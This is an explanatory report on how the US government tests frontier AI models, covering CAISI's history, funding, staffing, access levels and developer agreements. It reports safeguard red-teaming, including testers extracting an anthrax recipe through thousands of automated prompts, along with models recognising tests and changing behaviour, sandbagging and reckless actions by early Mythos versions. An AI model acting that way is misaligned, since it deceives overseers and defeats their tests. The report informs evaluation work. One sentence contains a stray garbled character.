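# How a national government can assess frontier AI models: the US White House evaluation arrangements of 2025 and 2026

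## What government testing of AI models is, and which US bodies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Specialists assess one by giving it tasks, recording how it performs, and judging what the results would mean if anyone could use the model. Developers already test their own models, and governments have begun to do so too, partly because a company has an interest in how its own product scores, and partly because some of the relevant knowledge, especially about weapons, is secret. Officials care most about pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing before the developer releases the model, because a release is hard to undo.

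The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that works through voluntary agreements with developers. Since June 2026, the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have also had a role under Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified test of AI hacking ability.

### What a test can measure

A test can measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when it acts on its own. A reassuring result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

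Capability is the most familiar of them. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of a model that the San Francisco developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute built a cyber range, a simulated company network, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, so the score is best read as a minimum. The network had no active defenders, however, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

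Testers call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do elicitation. Safeguards interfere with this work, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

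Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, need separate tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers added filters to their models' inputs and outputs in 2025 to stop the models from answering questions about weapons development. Testers try to get past such safeguards, and also check that they let ordinary work through, because a model that refused everything would seem safe but be useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview, covers both forbidden and harmless requests.

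Behaviour is harder to measure. Testers give the model a task and some tools and watch whether it does anything that nobody asked for or wanted. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by nearly every measure it had, but early versions had on rare occasions acted recklessly. The company held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use the model widely. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Good behaviour in a test is therefore a less reliable predictor of how a model will behave in real use.

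The US arrangements focus mainly on what AI models can do. CAISI's written mission refers to capabilities that may threaten national security, and to covert or malicious behaviour only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking ability.

### The steps from access to decision

Any system for testing AI models needs tests, people who can build and run them, access to the model, a threshold that marks a result as serious, someone with authority to decide what happens next, and a report. A single company can provide all of these, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented example.

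Anthropic's own researchers tested the model, along with outside groups, some of them government organisations. The in-house team had easy access to both the finished model and a version without safeguards. The tests covered hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the model's conduct when working alone, among much else. For its thresholds, the company used its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that require extra precautions at certain levels of ability. It then decided to withhold the model from the public and produced a report of more than 200 pages.

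Anthropic noted in that report that the policy had not required it to hold the model back, but the company's leaders chose to do so after looking at the hacking results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Tests had not clearly shown that the model reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic could not rule it out and released the model with stricter protections. Thresholds help, but in both cases someone still had to make a judgement under uncertainty and have the authority to act on it.

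In a government, different bodies handle the same steps. One agency may employ the testers, another may hold the secret threshold, and a third may have influence with the president. Under the voluntary US arrangements, the developer makes the final decision on release.

### One testing centre under three names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up within NIST after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* of August 2024. The order required developers to hand over the results of their own safety tests but did not have the government run independent tests. The institute got access to models through agreements with developers, first Anthropic and OpenAI.

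President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed the word "safety" from its name and announced its new purpose in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The 2024 institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety. The new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government, help write voluntary standards, and run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

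It is less clear how much the centre's work changed in practice. It kept testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026). NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) somewhat overstated the change when it said the administration had spent its first year dismantling every meaningful Biden-era AI safety effort.

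The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, gave the centre a larger role on paper. The plan said that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", a进passage praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). It made CAISI the lead evaluator of those risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security weakness. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to do this in partnership with the developers.

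The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, lists further work under the plan on understanding how models reach their outputs, keeping them under human control, protecting infrastructure from cyberattack, responding to AI incidents and gathering intelligence about foreign projects. The plan also called on NIST, CAISI and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. These were recommendations, and the plan did not appropriate money or create legal powers. In 2024 the committee had passed a bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, to authorise a similar centre by statute.

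On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the centre had accordingly been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the public record from 2025 and 2026 uses the older name, CAISI.

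Several other bodies have a hand in the work, and their roles are easy to confuse:

- CAISI evaluates American and foreign models for national security risks and deals with the companies that make them.
- NIST, its parent agency, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, including a widely applicable framework for managing AI risks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides under Executive Order 14409 which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, explains.
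- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues directives for the defence of civilian federal computer systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.
- The National Cyber Director runs the White House office for cybersecurity policy, which consulted technology companies about advanced models in spring 2026.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, led the writing of the AI Action Plan and oversees how agencies carry it out.

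### Why policy changed in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It restricted access because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

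Within a month the White House was considering a review of new models before their release. The New York Times broke the story on 4 May. According to its account, as relayed in AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), Mythos was the immediate catalyst. Officials wanted to avoid the political damage of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, and were also curious whether such models might be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some favoured giving the government first access to new models without any power to block them. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went further in public. According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he spoke of a possible order under which models would reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA is the agency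 that approves medicines before sale.

Mythos probably sped up a shift that had already begun in parts of the administration. The timing is consistent with Mythos having changed the government's position, but the reporting relies largely on unnamed officials and includes other causes. AFP's summary also mentions public anxiety about jobs, energy costs and mental health, concern from both parties in Congress, and the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a related plan, for the Pentagon to test models before government bodies used them, was being developed before Mythos appeared.

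Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by 20 May some security specialists considered the wider reaction to Mythos Preview overblown. On 11 June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead.

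That index mostly measures how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence on how well models find flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search. When the maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

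The officials who worried could point to a real jump in ability, though the thousands of discovered flaws that attracted so much attention were weaker evidence. The restriction did not last long for models of this class. On 9 June, Anthropic released one of them, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week earlier.

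### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the US AI Safety Institute follows at NIST.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
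- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump orders the change to "Super Intelligence", and technology companies sign a separate accord with the White House, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports.
- Early October 2026: President Trump announces a White House AI task force, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

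## Staff, money and leadership of the testing centre

CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). When the report appeared on 8 November 2026, the centre had also lost staff and had gone more than three months without a permanent director. Testing frontier models takes rare skills, and CAISI has to compete for people who have them with the companies whose models it tests.

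### The specialists a testing team needs

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for 34 new posts, 14 of them for AI research scientists, research engineers and AI evaluation scientists. People in these jobs connect a model to tools, write the prompts and programs that draw out its full ability, and then analyse what it did, much of which is slow reading. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has costed CAISI's work in detail, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or used brute force, and whether a bad question caused a failure.

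The list also includes two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Security researchers build the simulated networks and judge whether an attack that worked there would work elsewhere. Others attack the models' safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

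Judging whether such a recipe would work takes a biologist or a chemist, often one with a security clearance. NIST's careers page for the centre mentions biological security experts, but none of the 34 posts has "biologist" or "chemist" in its title, and only two are for physical scientists. CAISI probably expects to get much of this expertise from other agencies.

Statisticians matter because testers can often make only a few attempts at a hard task. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). A centre that handles unreleased models, some without safeguards, also needs people who can run secure computers, and NIST's list has three posts for IT specialists.

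### Why the government struggles to hire them

NIST budgeted a salary of $143,913 or $169,279 for each specialist post. AI companies offer pay packages worth millions of dollars to some of the same people, and a handful of these would use up CAISI's whole allocation.

Pay is not the only thing that attracts staff, however. According to The Star, staff at the British institute below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers to do what some call a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks safeguards, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The British maximum is higher than NIST's planned salaries but far below company pay.

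People who take a large pay cut to work at CAISI need some confidence that the job will last, and its history gives them little. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs imminently, and described the institute, then little more than a year old, as "gutted". Lawfare warned at the time that losing NIST's experts could slow American progress in AI. The institute survived, as its later evaluations show.

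Security clearances and citizenship rules further limit whom the centre can hire. Specialists must pass a background investigation, which can take months, before they work with secret weapons data. NIST requires the centre's employees to be US citizens, which rules out the many foreign researchers at American AI companies. It also expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage, because the people who best understand frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them and may own shares in those companies. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the British institute, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Selling removes the financial conflict, but few candidates will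 want to give up potential gains of that size for a government job.

Even indirect links to AI companies can draw criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how a technology adviser in the Biden White House used a little-known law to bring in staff. Both the adviser and the new staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Some people called this a conflict of interest.

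### CAISI's budget and size

The $10 million comes from the appropriations for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The Institute for Progress therefore puts the centre's operating budget for 2026 at about $15 million.

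The administration asked for considerably more for 2027. NIST's submission would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives the total as $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it.

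This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, so the administration evidently wanted a larger testing centre. But Congress decides the actual funding, and in June the House and Senate were still working on their versions. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

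CAISI's headcount is less clear. The submission lists 93 posts for NIST's entire AI programme in 2026 but does not give CAISI's share. If the centre's share of posts matched its share of funding, it would have about 18, but the two shares may well differ. The Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number.

The British AI Security Institute is much larger. It reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, though The Star counted roughly 100 employees in total. The institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, so the figure overstates what its own tests can use, but CAISI has reported nothing comparable. The institute can also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

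That capacity helps explain how the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. By then, no other government body outside the United States had received access to test it.

### What $10 million pays for

The Institute for Progress's method can be used to estimate how many people CAISI can afford. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration, in line with NIST's past spending. This gives a cost of about $350,000 per person per year. The method then adds 10% to total staff costs for other overheads. Finally, it adds 10% of the new total for contractors and grants and 8% for computing.

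Each dollar spent on staff therefore requires about 30 cents of other spending (1.10 × 1.18 = 1.298). A $10 million budget would leave $7.7 million for staff ($10 million ÷ 1.298), enough for 22 people. At the institute's ratios, two or three of them would be managers and support staff, leaving about 19 or 20 specialists. Computing would get just under $700,000.

The answer depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. The third row uses the average salary, about $152,000, of the specialist and programme posts in NIST's request. The last row splits the money as NIST's requested increase does, with only a third going to pay and benefits.

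| Assumption | People | Left for computing |
|---|---|---|
| All the money goes on staff at $350,000 each | 28 | Nothing |
| $350,000 each, with the Institute for Progress's other costs | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $274,000 each, with the same other costs | 28 | $0.7 million |
| Same division as in NIST's requested increase | 16 | Part of $6.8 million, which also covers contracts, equipment and grants |

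A centre with this budget can thus employ between 16 and 28 people, but the higher figures leave very little for computing. If CAISI tested a dozen important models in a year, $700,000 would come to less than $60,000 per model. Free access from the developers would lower the expense, but a centre with a small computing budget could still judge a model less dangerous than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap tests may understate a model's hacking ability.

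With the loan included, the figures in the second row rise to 33 people and $1 million for computing. With the $27 million the administration requested, they rise to 59 people and $1.8 million.

### Who wants CAISI to have more

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours a larger CAISI, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, including standards and international negotiations. Testing alone would cost less, but Britain already spends close to $84 million. With $26 million, close to the administration's request, CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.

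Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led a coalition that wrote to House appropriators on 21 April. The coalition asked them to raise both NIST's $55 million for AI and CAISI's $10 million, but did not say by how much. The signatories included AI safety groups, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software industry association.

OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger CAISI. Its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for permanent legal authorisation and funding, flexible hiring rules and access to classified computing. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) also asks Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI's proposal would leave decisions about release with developers, and the company wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once a national system exists. Its support is evidence that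 companies can accept a stronger CAISI, though only one that cannot block a model.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even British levels of funding might not give the centre the authority to do its job, because no statute sets out its responsibilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk.

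### Directors since April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns was out of the job within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on the Job* (2026) relays a Washington Post account based on unnamed sources. They said Burns started as director on a Monday and the White House forced the new director out that Thursday because officials were concerned about the job at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

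The Commerce Department gave its version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected someone else, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction".

Both versions could be right about the timing, since someone who starts work on a Monday can still be onboarding on Thursday. They differ mainly on who made the decision and why. The Post's explanation is consistent with the known quarrel with Anthropic but relies on anonymous sources, and the department gave no reason. Either way, CAISI lost a director with direct experience of two of the companies it deals with, and other researchers at those companies may now be less willing to apply.

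The replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The department's April statement had simply called Fall the centre's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership Fall would bring. CyberScoop reported that the department gave no further details about the departure.

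Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head. He had been sworn in at NIST only three weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent CAISI director "in the coming weeks", but had not done so sixteen weeks later. By then, CAISI's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, which has about 2,700 posts and faces the proposed budget cut. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the lack of stable leadership.

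The British institute also has an interim director, Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. A temporary head is less of a problem there because the institute also has a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director, who have all led teams at major AI companies or universities.

### Hiring routes and borrowed experts

Section 2(f) of Executive Order 14409 gives the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 60 days to expand hiring routes for one job, the Information Cybersecurity Specialist in the US Tech Force, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Tech Force recruits technologists for agencies across the government. FEDmanager's *Trump Administration Expands Tech Force to Hire Cybersecurity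 Talent* says the specialists will protect critical systems and digital infrastructure. Section 2(f) therefore does little for CAISI, which needs people to evaluate models. The Tech Force separately recruits software engineers and data scientists, some of whom might suit the centre.

CAISI has other ways to recruit staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to join through ordinary federal hiring, as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits. The Institute for Progress points to special pay authorities that let NIST pay senior scientists more than the standard federal maximum. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation that would let companies and charities fund fellowships. The foundation would need careful rules if AI developers were among the donors. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support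 the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a separate, federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool as industry.

CAISI arguably does not need to be large, because knowledge of nuclear weapons already sits in the Energy Department and its national laboratories, and the intelligence agencies have their own hackers. According to NIST, CAISI's mission is to develop and run evaluations with these bodies and with the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Even the Institute for Progress, which wants a much bigger centre, assumes that other agencies will help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so CAISI can hire fewer people. It also expects a good set of tests to last for years, so the engineers who build it can later move to other work. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, given how quickly models have improved at them.

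Other agencies can lend staff to CAISI or pay it for evaluation work. Borrowing staff works best for weapons science, where government already has expertise that takes decades to build. It is less promising for machine-learning engineers, whom every agency wants. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements piecemeal and insufficient even for its $26 million version of the centre.

Borrowing staff can move a shortage from one agency to another, as happened with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House cybersecurity office. Its head of policy, Thomas Lind, and a deputy policy official, Alexandra Seymour, both left in 2026, according to Government Executive's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*. Several people described a serious drop in morale, partly because of misgivings about how the office was handling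 AI and cybersecurity. The office filled Lind's post by borrowing Steve Casapulla, an infrastructure security executive at CISA. CISA then had to move another official into Casapulla's job and find an acting deputy for the division. CISA had already lost a significant share of its workforce over the previous year, and the homeland security secretary had testified that it needed to hire about 600 more people.

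## Access to the models: company agreements and legal powers

Even skilled testers can measure only what a developer lets them access. CAISI gets access through agreements with five American companies, and no federal law requires them to take part. The European Union, by contrast, can demand access to the most capable general-purpose models on its market and fine companies that refuse.

### What each level of access makes it possible to measure

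Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they can send prompts to a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) detail the alternatives in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, drawing on companies' published test reports and on research with downloadable models. Their main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where testers miss a model's dangerous ability.

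Testing the public product is the weakest arrangement. Filters and refusal training hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few attempts for a reliable result. By the time testers find a danger, the public already has access to it. However, these tests show fairly well what an ordinary customer can get from the product, and they usually need no special arrangement with the developer.

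Testers who get an early version of a model can find problems while the company still has time to fix them. But the developer may keep changing the model during the test, so the version testers examine may differ from the one customers get. Testers also often have little time. In 2025 the British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider three weeks or less too short for most testers to design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. Testers with so little time rely on existing tests and simple prompts, which mostly catch the obvious weaknesses.

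Testers can measure a model's capabilities better on a version with reduced safeguards. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the separate filters on prompts and answers. For tests of the safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and the British institute several versions of their filters, details of how the filters work, lists of known weaknesses and the scores that the filters assigned. With the scores, a tester can see whether a reworded prompt came closer to getting through, not only that it failed.

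Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the public often sees only a summary of it. The full text can show whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge, refused the task, or used a tool that broke. It can also contain signs of dangerous intentions that do not appear in the answer. But the record is imperfect because models do not always write down what determined their answers.

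Some developers have also let testers see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, so the testers need far fewer samples. Suppose a model would pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a pathogen 30% of the time. Twenty attempts would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10), whereas a tester who can see the probabilities can read the 30% directly. The method works well for short answers but is much less useful for a hacking task that takes the model thousands of steps.

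If testers have the right to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further, they can use their own examples to bring out abilities that prompts failed to reveal. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. The right to fine-tune matters most for models that customers will be able to train themselves, including any whose weights the developer plans to publish. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can usually train the safeguards away. Testers must interpret the results carefully, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities.

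The deepest access covers the weights and the calculations the model performs as it runs. Testers can then alter its internal states and look for hidden behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In downloadable models, researchers have used this method to find harmful behaviour that prompts alone had missed. Charnock and colleagues write that no outside evaluator has yet tried the method on a closed commercial model, so its benefit for the leading American models is a plausible extrapolation. Testers would not need their own copy of the weights, because the developer could keep them on its servers and offer a controlled connection, or have the testers work on site.

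Models that a company uses only internally are harder for the government to get access to, because there is no release date to prompt a test. Yet such a model may be more capable than any on sale, and it could cause harm if someone stole it or if it acted recklessly on the company's systems. To judge that risk, testers would need to know how the model performs, which employees can use it, and what it has permission to do. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but NIST describes the agreements as covering models "before they are publicly available". NIST has not made clear whether a company must tell CAISI about a model it never intends to release.

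Charnock and colleagues group these forms of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, versions without safeguards, reasoning text | Dangerous topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, general statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
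| 2 | Further training, word probabilities, filter responses | Detailed internal test methods, settings of the released product | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Full view of internal calculations, custom training methods | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

They believe frontier companies could offer level 2 today without much security risk. Judging by what NIST and the companies have disclosed, CAISI has about level 1 access, with parts of level 2 in its work on filters. It may well have more, since much of the arrangement is secret. Executive Order 14409 asks for at most 30 days of early access, or about 21 business days.

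### The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two parties intend to do and often create no enforceable duties. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

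CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither side has published what changed. Judging only by the centre's new mission, the new terms may focus more narrowly on national security, but they could also be much like the old ones.

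On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says they cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and research. The later assessments matter because a company can connect a released model to new tools, and users discover ways around safeguards that nobody thought of during testing. NIST also lists broader purposes, including information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how the US compares with its competitors. The agreements are therefore partly meant to inform the government, whatever a developer does with the results.

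The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where specialists can base their questions on secret knowledge about weapons and keep both the questions and the answers secret. In an unclassified test, they would have to use substitutes, such as published science that resembles a dangerous step. NIST has not reported how many of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations took place in classified settings.

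Specialists from other agencies may join the tests. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The institute set up the group in November 2024, with initial members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, including the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. NIST describes the task force as a channel for expertise and feedback, and mentions no power to approve or reject a model.

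The government has not published the texts of the agreements, so outsiders do not know how long before release a company must hand over a model, or whether it must do so for every important model. They also do not know whether CAISI can read the full reasoning text or train the models further, who decides what to publish, or how either side can end the arrangement. Two agreements could both provide for "pre-deployment evaluation" even if one gave CAISI a month with a helpful-only model and the other gave it three days with a nearly finished product.

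NIST notes that the agreements were written to allow a quick response to advances in AI. That flexibility is useful when methods change every few months, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

### Developers with no known agreement

The most important company without an agreement is Meta, which the New York Times described as the only major American developer not to have one. In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, according to a Times account relayed in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. A Commerce Department spokesperson played down the pressure, telling the Times that such discussions were "standard practice" for CAISI, Herald Corp reported.

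No signed agreement between Meta and CAISI was publicly known by early December. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the accord concerns companies' internal controls and outside auditors, and does not give CAISI access to models. Nvidia and Amazon also develop AI models, but neither is among the five companies CAISI has named as partners. The Times evidently did not count them as major developers for this purpose.

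The gap mattered because Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April, and Herald Corp reported that industry observers considered it broadly competitive with its rivals. An outside firm, Apollo Research, did test the model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found the highest rate it had seen of "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model recognised it was being tested. Meta followed up and found evidence that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. So a company without a government agreement can still have its models examined by competent people. But a private firm would ordinarily lack the classified knowledge available to government testers and, like CAISI, it depends on the developer for access.

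The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission. CAISI can examine such open-weight models more deeply than many American ones, but only after their public release.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

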